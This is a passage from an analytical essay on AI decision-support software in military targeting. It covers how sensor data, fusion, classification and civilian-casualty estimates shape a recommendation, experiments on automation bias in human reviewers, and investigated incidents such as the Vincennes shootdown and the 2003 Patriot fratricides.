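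Review can still help if it works as a veto. When an attack requires a human reviewer's approval as well as the machine's decision, even a reviewer who is the worse judge overall will stop some of the machine's mistakes, provided that the two do not make the same ones. The reviewer will also block some lawful attacks.

Asaro argued that a human's presence is necessary but not sufficient. He thought it irresponsible to design systems that make rushed or ill-informed decisions more likely, and he warned against lowering the standard for machines just because an army can reduce people to a machine's level. He also wanted reviewers to be well informed, but that requirement doesn't settle where their information comes from. A trained reviewer with ample time and detailed information may still know only what the machine under review has supplied.

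### From sensor to screen

In the proposed strike, data about the man go through several stages before the operator sees a recommendation. Each stage loses some information and reflects somebody's earlier decision about what matters.

An army may have a man's phone records because phones are easy to monitor, but no record of what he says in his kitchen or of neighbours who own no phone. Sensors also miss hidden things, and *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the ICRC, warns against treating an object's absence from the data as proof that it is not there. Some equipment discards material before anyone looks at it. To save bandwidth, a remote camera may send back only the parts of its feed that its software classes as relevant. An operator may then see a clip of two soldiers holding weapons but not the footage of one of them beginning to surrender. The data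 also reflects whom the army has chosen to watch, so an army that has aimed its sensors at fighters will know far more about them than about the families next door.

Fusion combines the sources into one picture. For the dot on the operator's map to be right, the phone must belong to the man, he must be carrying it, and its signal must place it in the correct house. If each of these has a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is

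0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

A dot on the operator's display looks just as definite at 73 per cent confidence as at 99. Early in the Iraq War, according to the ICRC report, American forces often located targets with coordinates accurate only to within 100 metres, and a circle of that radius can contain many houses. When sources disagree, a person or a rule has to determine which one is used, and the combined picture may not show the disagreement. An enemy who knows this can broadcast false signals.

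Classification then attaches a label. The threshold for calling someone a fighter reflects a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake would be, and the label does not show how close to the threshold the man was. A display can also show the score, but a score of 85 per cent measures how well he matches earlier patterns, which is imperfect evidence that he is a fighter. The patterns may also be misleading. An ICRC blog post mentions reports from drone warfare that biased labelling and interpretation of data helped to make people targets largely because they seemed to belong to certain tribes. A police officer who lawfully carries a rifle is at similar risk if the software has learned to associate rifles with fighters.

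Labelled people then go into a ranked list. Blanchard and Bruun note that software that sets priorities influences which potential targets its users see and focus on. Someone has to choose those priorities. A planning tool that puts speed above everything else will rank a strike on a crowded street now above one on an empty road at midnight. Ranking can also interfere with the duty to choose, among targets of similar value, the one that endangers civilians least. A commander cannot make that comparison if the screen shows only the top of a list ordered by military value.

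A recommendation combines work that several people used to do. One analyst might have identified a man and another estimated his importance, while a planner compared ways of reaching him and a weapons specialist chose the bomb. Any of them could have objected. An integrated system can do all of this and present a single plan, which leaves the user with little to judge except whether to rely on the system. Such systems are attractive because they are fast. In one study cited in the ICRC report, a planning tool cut a 16-hour process to 20 minutes. The recommended plan is the one that scores best on a measure somebody chose, and the screen may not show lower-ranked plans, such as waiting until the man leaves the house.

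Finally, a language model may write out reasons for the recommendation. If the operator asks for the case against it, the model will draw that case from the same file, with the same map marker on the same house. Screen layout can also mislead people, as confusing displays did in 1988 when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner.

These choices need not be mistakes. Blanchard and Bruun point out that designers intend such systems to give a reduced picture of the battlefield, because nobody could use the full one. Human staffs also filter and summarise, and Shany and Shereshevsky note that commanders may rely too heavily on their intelligence officers. But a commander can ask an intelligence officer what the briefing left out, and why. Much decision support relies on opaque models. According to the ICRC post, users of these models may be unable to find out why the system proposes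 a course of action, and staff may be unable to find and correct its mistakes.

### Proportionality in numbers

The estimate of civilian deaths on the operator's screen also depends on choices that the screen does not show. A simple method would multiply the number of houses within range of the blast by the people in each house, the share of them at home and the chance that someone at home dies. With three houses, five people in each, 40 per cent of them at home in the afternoon and a one in four chance of death, the estimate is

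3 × 5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 1.5 deaths.

Now suppose that relatives have fled to these houses from another district, so that each holds ten people, and that fighting nearby keeps 80 per cent of them indoors. The estimate becomes

3 × 10 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 6 deaths.

The houses and the bomb have not changed. Real methods are more elaborate, but they also use tables of how many people a type of place usually contains, and war changes how many people are there. An operator who sees only the figure 1.5 cannot tell that it was calculated for a normal afternoon.

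The figure also depends on what the model's designers decided to count. The law covers injuries and damage to civilian property as well as deaths, but deaths are easier to model. A model may also leave out harm from secondary explosions, or harm to patients when a clinic loses its electricity.

Armies sometimes use the estimate of civilian deaths to determine who must approve a strike. For example, a colonel might be allowed to approve a strike with an estimate of up to three civilian deaths, while anything higher must go to a general. American forces used limits of this kind, called non-combatant casualty cut-off values, but had dropped them from their doctrine by 2018. The limit only determines who may approve the strike, but people can easily mistake it for a limit on what the law allows. If the estimate is 1.5 and the limit is three, the colonel may feel no need to ask whether killing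 the target justifies even one civilian death, or whether a strike at another hour would kill no civilians.

Software that gives a verdict on proportionality as well as an estimate needs a rate for weighing military advantage against lives. Hill and Brandt, the two commanders who disagreed about that rate, would probably both use the one that came with the system. A green light for "proportionate" would then depend on a judgement they disagreed about, made by someone the operator could not identify. That person would also have set the rate without knowing about this man or the state of the campaign on the day of the strike.

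Estimates are still useful, because a commander without one may assume that the houses are empty. Staff can also check an estimate against the deaths that investigators later find and correct the method, which is difficult to do with a hunch. Blanchard and Bruun mention suggestions that AI could improve these estimates by mapping critical infrastructure. But better estimates improve only the factual half of the comparison. The ICRC insists that people must determine whether the harm would be excessive. It adds that relying on one system's output alone for a legal assessment is unlikely to satisfy the duty to consider all available sources.

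### Where more information stops helping

More information usually improves a decision, but it can also leave the operator with no judgement to make, or no chance to make one. The remedy depends on how this happens.

If the system has already weighed everything relevant to a proposed strike, including the ceasefire that the target's death might ruin, the operator can only agree with it or be wrong. With enough time, though, the operator could work through the recommendation and come to agree for their own reasons, as someone who works through another person's proof comes to accept the theorem. This would partly satisfy the authority version of the argument, although it would not change who died. In practice, as the ICRC report stresses, no system can account for every factor in a complex environment, and the more likely danger is that the operator believes it has.

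An operator may also receive more information than anyone could weigh in the time available. Forty cases in an eight-hour shift leave 12 minutes for each. If every file has 30 items, and each item takes a minute to check, the operator can check 12 items in every file, or check everything for 16 people and leave the other 24 cases undecided. More time or fewer cases would solve the problem, and the ICRC describes "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. But armies want this software largely because it is fast, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that greater speed allows more attacks before better information arrives. Software can also summarise each file in seconds, which gives the operator more time to think, but the system then chooses which facts the operator sees.

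This kind of selection does harm however much time the operator has. A judge who hears only the prosecution can reason perfectly and still convict an innocent person. A file might leave out that the target of a proposed strike repairs phones for a living, which would explain why he calls six fighters and often changes handsets. An extra hour spent thinking about the calls would probably make the operator more confident that he is a fighter.

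The operator here needs evidence from another source, or relevant knowledge that did not come from the system. The ICRC report cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disregarded a false warning of incoming American missiles in 1983. The system showed five missiles, and Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more. His reasoning relied on general knowledge about nuclear war, which no fault in the warning system could have affected.

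### Two reviewers

An invented example shows how much the source of the evidence can matter. A system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 80 per cent are lawful. One reviewer has independent evidence about each target, and approves 95 per cent of the lawful ones and 20 per cent of the unlawful ones. A second reviewer sees only the system's case for each target. Nearly every case looks convincing, so this reviewer approves 98 per cent of the lawful targets and 95 per cent of the unlawful ones.

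| Review | Lawful targets approved | Unlawful targets approved | Unlawful share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| With independent evidence | 760 | 40 | 5% |
| With the system's case only | 784 | 190 | 19.5% |

The reviewer who sees only the system's case has read 1,000 files and stopped ten unlawful attacks. An army could still prefer this reviewer, who lets more lawful attacks go ahead and probably works faster.

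Let *a* be the share of lawful targets that a reviewer approves and *b* the share of unlawful ones. The odds that an approved target is unlawful are the original odds multiplied by *b*/*a*. In the example, the odds start at 200 to 800, or 0.25. Review using independent evidence multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, while review using only the system's own case multiplies them by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. Strictness alone does not change the odds. A reviewer who refused half the files at random would halve the number of attacks, but a fifth of the remaining attacks would still be unlawful.

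Improving the machine also helps. If 95 per cent of its proposals were lawful, about 4.9 per cent of the targets approved by a reviewer who saw only the machine's case would be unlawful. That is about as good as independent review of the worse machine, so defenders of the technology have a fair reason to invest in accuracy. Independent review of the better machine would reduce the share to 1.1 per cent. An army may also be tempted to use a better machine more. If it proposed 4,000 targets and the reviewer saw only its case, 190 unlawful attacks would get through, the same number as with the worse machine and 1,000 proposals.

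An army could not tell from approval rates which of the two kinds of reviewer it had, because a careful reviewer of an excellent system would also approve nearly everything. It could find out by including files on people it knew to be civilians and counting how many the reviewer approved. The percentages for the two reviewers are assumptions. Experiments on how people respond to machine advice offer some evidence about which reviewer real operators resemble.

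### Distance, time and safety

The operator seems better placed to judge than a soldier under fire. If a car approaches a checkpoint without slowing down, the soldier there has a few seconds to decide and may die by waiting. An operator who has followed the car from a drone for half an hour may have seen a family get into it, and can watch a little longer without being in danger.

Asaro uses this point against autonomous weapons, arguing that remote control already removes many of the pressures that cause mistakes, by taking soldiers out of immediate danger, without automating the decision to kill. Kellenberger's remark that weapons used from a safe distance often allow time for greater precautions supports the same conclusion. Software may also help. Blanchard and Bruun note that filtering intelligence can spare people from reading it all and give them the opportunity for "higher-order thinking".

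This is a good argument, and it fits the proposed strike in one respect, since nobody is shooting at the operator. But it depends on the sensors, the time and the safety, and an operator with a live picture and half an hour would have these advantages without any recommendation from a machine. An army that uses software to go from five strikes a day to fifty may take away the time that made the remote operator a better judge. A remote operator may also know less about the man than a soldier who had patrolled his street for months and might have taken a phone to him for repair.

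The quality of the data also limits the advantage. One critic of *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller's defence of machines, called their superior accuracy dubious on present evidence, and others expected incomplete and incorrect data to make such systems brittle and biased. *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) repeats the prediction that fighting with machines "will eventually be more ethical and more humane", but accepts that the critics' points are "well taken". The critics were writing about autonomous weapons, but an adviser that works from the same data has the same weakness. Remote operators' judgement is therefore most reliable when they can watch a person directly for some time, and much less reliable when the case consists of phone records.

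### Whether advice differs from autonomy

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic, in a dispute with the US Department of Defense, refused to let its language models be used in fully autonomous weapons. Drawing the line at full autonomy makes sense only if having a human authorise each attack makes an important difference. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini write that decision support and autonomous weapons "crucially differ" in the control they give human operators. Shany and Shereshevsky go further and treat this as a difference in kind.

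Shany and Shereshevsky argued against autonomous weapons on the ground that people must be able to spare someone whom the law allows them to kill. They think this argument does not extend to software whose recommendations operators usually follow, even if those operators suffer badly from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. They assume such bias for the sake of argument, but call the assumption questionable. An operator who defers presumably believes that the software is better at identifying lawful targets. The operator can still make the separate choice to spare a lawful target, and deferring is itself a choice.

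They also say that the formal ability to choose is what matters to them, however strong the pressure. Soldiers in battle act under fear, orders and the influence of their comrades, but they are still legally responsible for their crimes. Similarly, an operator who feels compelled to approve can still refuse, so the person on the screen still has some chance of being spared.

A commander who studies the software's record and decides to defer to it for a month, approving whatever it recommends, has made a choice. But so has a commander who launches an autonomous weapon for a month. If one general decision were enough in the first case, it would be enough in the second. The difference must be that the first commander can still reject the next name on the list, and this is a real difference even if the commander never does so.

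Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) that decision support can damage human judgement as much as an autonomous weapon does. With an autonomous weapon, people make a general decision in advance about what counts as a target, and the weapon applies it to circumstances they could not foresee. With decision support, software correlates data to produce a profile of a target ready for attack. The operator who approves it lacks the context needed to interpret the data, so the approval does not amount to a legal assessment. On this view, the human is there mainly to make the system look legitimate to the public. Villar makes an exception for systems that only present information and leave people to work out who may be a lawful target.

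That exception is hard to apply. A map of every phone near a rocket launcher only presents information, but it omits everyone without a phone and suggests that the people it shows are connected to the launcher. And an operator who receives a finished profile can sometimes ask for a drone flight or a second source. Villar's objection therefore holds only for some arrangements, but it does identify how a nomination changes the question being asked. An analyst who starts with the information has to ask whether the army may attack anyone there, whereas an operator who starts with a nomination tends to ask whether anything is wrong with it. The operator can find nothing wrong without ever having made a case for the killing.

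The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Shany and Shereshevsky ask whether the outcome is still open, and with decision support it is. They expressly leave aside whether people can adequately verify what the software produces, and concede that the legality of these systems mostly depends on their accuracy and reliability. Villar asks whether anyone has judged the attack. The argument for a human decision requires that judgement, and an operator's power to refuse does not show that anyone has made it.

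Blanchard and Bruun say that at worst an army uses decision support as a "de facto" autonomous weapon, with operators who passively approve what it recommends. They describe experimental programmes that connect the software to fire control, so that it can cue a weapon for the user automatically, leaving few steps between a recommendation and a shot. Even then, the operator has the advantage of considering a particular man at a particular moment. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to judge a type of target beforehand, and that judgement may be out of date when the weapon strikes. But an operator with ninety seconds, one name and no second source can do little with that advantage.

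## How people judge when a machine advises them

An operator with ninety seconds to judge one name on a screen will still reach a decision, but Sharkey argues in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* that people in this position use the wrong kind of reasoning. He relies on an old distinction in psychology, which Daniel Kahneman made famous, between deliberative and automatic reasoning. Deliberative reasoning is slow and effortful, and people need it for something like a diplomatic decision. Automatic reasoning is fast and habitual, and is good enough for riding a bicycle. It comes first, and overriding it takes attention and memory, which stress or a tight deadline can use up.

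Sharkey lists four things that people do when they reason automatically. They suppress doubt, so that an ambiguous target seems plainly legitimate. They invent causes and intentions, joining fragments of information into a coherent story. In his example, an observer sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck and takes the rakes for rifles. They tend to accept suggestions and then notice whatever confirms them. They also judge from the evidence in view without asking what is missing. A man firing a rifle may look hostile to an observer who has not looked round and seen the wolf hunting his goats.

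Suppose software has labelled the truck a weapons delivery before an analyst sees the footage. The objects are long and thin, the men are hurrying and it is barely light, all of which fits the label. It fits farm work equally well, but an analyst who already has one explanation has little reason to look for another. With a minute to decide, the analyst may never ask whether there is a farm nearby.

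Sharkey draws most of this from general psychology and cites one experiment on weapons, in which the engineer M. L. Cummings studied an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate.

### The first experiments on automation bias

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias as using a machine's output in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses something, such as a school next to the target, because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

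In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 student volunteers fly a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, while the others had only their instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the students with the computer had far lower response rates than the others.

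*Automation*, a summary of this research, attributes the omission errors to the presence of the aid rather than to general carelessness, because people without the aid faced the same events. It also reports that the aid modestly improved performance when it worked correctly. Professional pilots made both kinds of error in related studies, so inexperience does not fully explain them.

An aid can therefore help in ordinary cases and do harm in the rare ones where it fails. Heller cites a review which found that people trust accurate systems more, and that the more they trust a system, the less likely they are to notice its failures. More accurate software can still reduce the number of mistakes that get through, even if operators catch a smaller share of them. Suppose that a program is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and its operator catches half of the mistakes, so that 50 get through. An improved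 version is wrong in only 10 cases, but the operator has come to trust it and catches just one, so nine get through. The new version is better for anyone who cares only about the number of mistakes, but worse for anyone who wants a person to judge every killing, because the operator now contributes very little.

### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested commission errors in a simulated drone war. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs in turn, for 650 milliseconds each. Each photograph carried a tick for enemy fighters or a wavy line for civilians. Participants then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

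Before starting, participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike. The robot warned them that it could be wrong. They did not know that it was agreeing and disagreeing with them at random.

| | Students in a laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
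| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed, the online group's final answers were less accurate than a coin toss. This fall in accuracy applies only to the trials with a disagreement, which were half of the total. The robot's appearance made little difference. Even a plain machine that gave its answer in a text box changed people's minds in 65 per cent of disagreements. When the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their answer and became more confident in it, though the robot's agreement was no evidence that they were right.

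It is tempting to conclude that the participants stopped thinking, but deferring to the robot would have been sensible if it had been as good as they believed. Let *p* be the chance that the person is right and *q* the chance that the adviser is right, independently of the person. When the two disagree about a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the adviser is

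*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)].

When a person and an adviser disagree, the adviser is more likely to be right than wrong if it is the more accurate of the two. For a student who was right 72 per cent of the time, an adviser with 90 per cent accuracy would have been right in 78 per cent of disagreements. The robot in the study had 50 per cent accuracy and was right in 28 per cent of them. The online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Since they believed the robot was better at the task, it was reasonable for them to change their answers.

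Their mistake was to believe that the robot was reliable when nobody had shown them that it had a good record. They also had little chance of discovering the mistake. An adviser with 90 per cent accuracy would have disagreed with a typical student in about four of the 12 trials, and the robot disagreed in six. Few people would notice that difference without feedback. An operator who rarely learns whom an attack killed would have much the same difficulty judging a machine's accuracy.

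Participants were less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which suggests that it is somewhat harder to persuade people to kill than to persuade them not to.

### Experience with AI

People differ in how readily they defer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received an adviser's opinion and could change their answer. The experimenters varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether it was right.

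Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. Those with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with moderate scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

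The differences are modest, and changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was as likely to be right as wrong. But among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with more experience of AI used the advice better. About half of the relevant changes by the least experienced corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70 per cent for the most experienced. Attitudes to AI also matter. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment with real and computer-generated faces, which found that AI may more easily mislead people who view it positively.

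Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public group. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the estimated rates are 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public group, after adjusting for differences between the two.

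Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in military decisions and in AI explains the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The public also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

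### Rejecting good advice

The opposite error, known as algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when it deserves to be followed. Kahn and colleagues report that it was much commoner than automation bias, at about 45 per cent in both groups. That figure is doubtful. Each person had five easier rounds, and AI advice made up four of the nine possible conditions, so 702 people should have received AI advice in about

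702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560

of those rounds. The percentages for the public use a total of 1,592 rounds, which must be nearly all of them. Kahn and colleagues describe the analysis as covering advice that contradicted the first answer, but the total leaves room for rounds in which the advice agreed with it. Someone who was right at first, received correct advice and changed nothing therefore seems to count as having rejected it. They do concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

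There is better evidence on when people stick to their own view. In Holbrook and colleagues' laboratory experiment, students who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had initially been 66 per cent confident on average, and those who gave way 49 per cent. In the nine-country survey, participants with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, and those who had got every practice aircraft wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn also cite research showing that people distrust a system they have seen fail, even if it is normally reliable. Heller gives the example of the American destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker in 2017 after its captain refused to trust a new navigation system that had proved "glitchy".

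People tend to accept too much of a machine's advice when they are unsure of their own judgement and the machine seems competent. They tend to reject too much of it when they are confident or have recently seen the machine make a mistake. A person's confidence and one recent failure are both poor guides to whether the machine is right this time.

The danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a machine's advice depends on what the advice is. If the software nominates a target, an operator who wrongly rejects the nomination leaves a fighter alive, at least temporarily, while one who wrongly accepts it may kill a civilian. But if the software warns that a building is a hospital, an operator who distrusts machines endangers civilians. Teaching operators only to be suspicious would make them worse at heeding such warnings.

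### How far volunteers can stand in for crews

Horowitz and Kahn argued in 2023 that the general public was a fair substitute for the relatively junior personnel who identify aircraft, because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to perform differently. The cadets' results weaken this argument, since they followed wrong advice less than half as often. But the cadets were also students, who volunteered in return for a tiny amount of course credit, and most had yet to command anyone.

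Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants had to remember a symbol rather than weigh evidence about a person, and they could not ask for another photograph or consult a colleague. Trained crews usually can, and they know that they may have to answer for a mistake. These differences should make crews more careful than the volunteers. But crews also work long shifts under orders and may have seen hundreds of sound recommendations before the first bad one, which should make them less careful. The volunteers' survey took only 12 minutes, so they had no time to become complacent.

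These experiments do not show that real operators change their minds in 58 or 67 per cent of disagreements with a machine. The general pattern is more likely to carry over, because uncertainty increased deference among both students and older adults, and pilots made the same kinds of error as students. None of the experiments used a language model as an adviser, so the evidence on language models is thinner. An operator may find a well-written paragraph about a target more persuasive than a one-word label, or may find more in it to question.

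### What improves people's judgement

Explaining a machine's advice can help operators, but it can also create new problems. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, considers dashboards that show part of an AI's reasoning. Puscas thinks they can help with trust and understanding, but that they also make the operator's job more complex and can themselves compromise control. Kahn and colleagues conclude from a 2025 review that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The measures that worked best made people engage critically with the AI's output and verify it independently.

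Telling people how reliable a system is changes how much they rely on it. The cadets switched answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they heard that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when they heard it was still being tested. In the experiment, the supposedly well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others, so the difference does not show well-calibrated trust, although Kahn and colleagues interpret it that way. It was reasonable for the cadets to respond to the label, but the value of such a label depends on the testing behind it. These experiments described the reliability of the adviser as a whole and did not test a score for each case, such as the percentage match that a targeting system might display.

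The evidence conflicts most on training. Heller cites research in which automation complacency affected experts and novices, teams and individuals alike, and warning people to verify the machine's output did not prevent it. The cadets' better results offer some hope that training helps, although they were not randomly assigned to it. The two findings are compatible if a general warning does little and years of practice do more. Puscas adds that operators will need new kinds of training for systems that keep learning after deployment, because their understanding of how such a system behaves can go out of date.

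Another proposal is to make people decide before they see the advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation first, or giving advice only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar measures reduced overreliance. But their own participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed. Committing to an answer is evidently not enough if the person has little evidence for it. Unlike Holbrook's participants, an operator who had spent ten minutes with the raw footage would have reasons to weigh against the machine's. Holbrook's experiment cannot show whether answering first helped, because no comparison group saw the advice at the start.

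Rules about blame may matter as much as the design of the screen. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp expect people to doubt their own judgement when it differs from that of a machine with a good record, and to grow more hesitant as the record improves. They want states to encourage justified overrides and hold people responsible for unjustified ones that cause harm. Unless an army held operators equally responsible for careless approvals that cause harm, agreeing with the machine every time would be safest for their careers.

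### Poor judges without a machine

Heller thinks the problem goes much deeper than automation. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and controls fear and anger. He uses the same distinction as Sharkey, and cites an estimate that people make almost 95 per cent of their decisions automatically. That figure must include many trivial decisions, but he expects the share to be even higher in combat.

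Heller lists many human failings. In one experiment, American military cadets had to decide quickly whether a man was holding a gun or a harmless object. They mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. Operators of the Patriot air defence system who received conflicting information about an aircraft judged it differently depending on which piece came first. In a RAND Corporation scenario, a commander bombs a white jeep with a black roof because enemy officials are travelling in one, without asking how many other cars in the area look the same.

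Fatigue and fear worsen people's judgement. Performance on one task involving decisions and short-term memory fell by 25 per cent for each day without sleep. Among severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59 per cent were willing to obey an order to shoot at people not positively identified as combatants. Police officers whom researchers had made highly anxious shot almost one in five surrendering suspects, nearly twice the rate of calmer officers. Army Rangers and Navy SEALs in a stressful exercise showed greater mental deficits than alcohol intoxication produces. Angry American soldiers were also more likely to hit or verbally abuse non-combatants.

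Heller doubts that training can do much to correct these biases. Naval officers who watched for hostile aircraft in a realistic simulation neglected base rates and remembered mainly what supported their conclusions. The experienced officers were as biased as the trainees. Reviews for the American and Canadian militaries were also pessimistic about teaching people to avoid such errors.

This seriously weakens the capability version of the argument, because machines have to be compared with tired and frightened soldiers as well as with ideal ones. But Heller's studies measured only human performance, so they do not show that a machine would have done better on the same tasks, and Holbrook and colleagues point out that a machine trained on human decisions can pick up human biases. Many of the worst results also come from people who were exhausted or felt threatened, so they apply more to a soldier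 at a checkpoint than to an operator in an office. The findings on Patriot crews and naval officers are more relevant to the proposed strike, because those people were judging from screens.

Heller's catalogue of biases also counts against relying on a human check. If operators are as biased as he believes, their approval does little to make a machine's recommendation safe. Governments cannot consistently defend targeting software by saying that humans make the decisions and also cite his evidence that humans decide badly. Heller accepts this and argues against requiring real-time human control of autonomous weapons. He prefers what Cummings calls "meaningful human certification", in which, before the battle begins, people choose lawful targets or types of target and establish that the weapon can attack them at least as well as soldiers could. This lets them deliberate without noise, exhaustion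 or a deadline of seconds.

That is an advantage, but the people who deliberate do not have the facts of the particular case. They can decide that men loading rifles onto trucks at the front are lawful targets, but they cannot see that the men in this case are holding rakes rather than rifles.

Heller's choice between hurried judgement during the attack and calm judgement beforehand also leaves out some cases where armies use decision support. For example, an operator reviewing a man who will be at home all evening may have hours. In *Staying in the loop* (2016), Sharkey proposes combining the best of human abilities with the best of computer functions, using the psychology of decisions to design the controls. Heller's own evidence gives this some support. He reports that the only promising way to reduce the effect of emotion on decisions is to change how the choice is presented, as when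 a cafeteria puts the healthy food first. He adds that soldiers in combat cannot choose their circumstances, which is true of a patrol under fire. But an army chooses how long an operator's shift lasts, how many names come up during it, and whether the recommendation appears before or after the evidence.

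## Strikes in which people decided with much information

People who order a real attack may never learn whether they were right unless somebody investigates, whereas researchers who run an experiment know the right answer and can count the mistakes. Enough is known about five cases to ask what information people had, how long they had to use it, who made which judgements, and whether more information or time would have changed the outcome. Official bodies have investigated four of them. The evidence on the fifth, Gaza, comes mostly from journalists and the unnamed officers they interviewed.

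| Case | Deaths | Time available | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | 290 | Under four minutes | Human error despite good data |
| Patriot batteries, 2003 | 3 | About a minute in the first shootdown | Deference to bad data |
| Kabul, 2021 | 10 | About eight hours | Shared misreading |
| Gaza, from 2023 | No agreed figure for these systems | Reportedly about 20 seconds a name | Review too thin to count as judgement |
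| Minab, 2026 | More than 150 | Years to correct the record, minutes for much of the list | Deference to bad data, with little review |

### An airliner over the Persian Gulf

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed everyone on board. The ship carried Aegis, the navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft, and was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter.

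Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded. The recording shows the aircraft climbing steadily within a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code, while crew members in the ship's operations room were reporting that it was descending and speeding up. One of them had also reported a military code, which he had probably picked up from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas because he had left his equipment set to that location.

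The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after he first heard of the aircraft as a possible threat. An officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. But most of what Rogers heard suggested that the aircraft was hostile, and nobody had answered the ship's radio warnings. According to Fogarty's report, the crew engaged in "scenario fulfillment": once they had accepted the military code, they unconsciously made later data fit the attack they expected.

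The crew misread good data, and the equipment made that mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of Rogers showed the aircraft's position and heading but not its altitude, which crew members had to read off small displays and call out. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended adding altitude to the large screens.

More information would not have helped Rogers, because his ship already had the aircraft's altitude, which was the fact that mattered. More time might have helped, but he could not safely wait long. The aircraft was covering about six miles a minute and was roughly ten miles away when he fired. A second person assigned only to check the altitude would have needed a few seconds. David Carlson commanded the nearby frigate *Sides*, which, unlike Rogers's ship, was not in a gunfight. He later wrote that he had followed the same aircraft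 and judged it no threat.

Of the five cases, this one most supports trusting a machine over a frightened crew. A program comparing successive altitudes would not have mistaken a climb for a descent, but it would still have needed a way to reject the false military code.

### Friendly aircraft in the Iraq War

In three incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the error started in the machine, the Patriot missile system. On 23 March an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between these two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar, but nobody was hurt.

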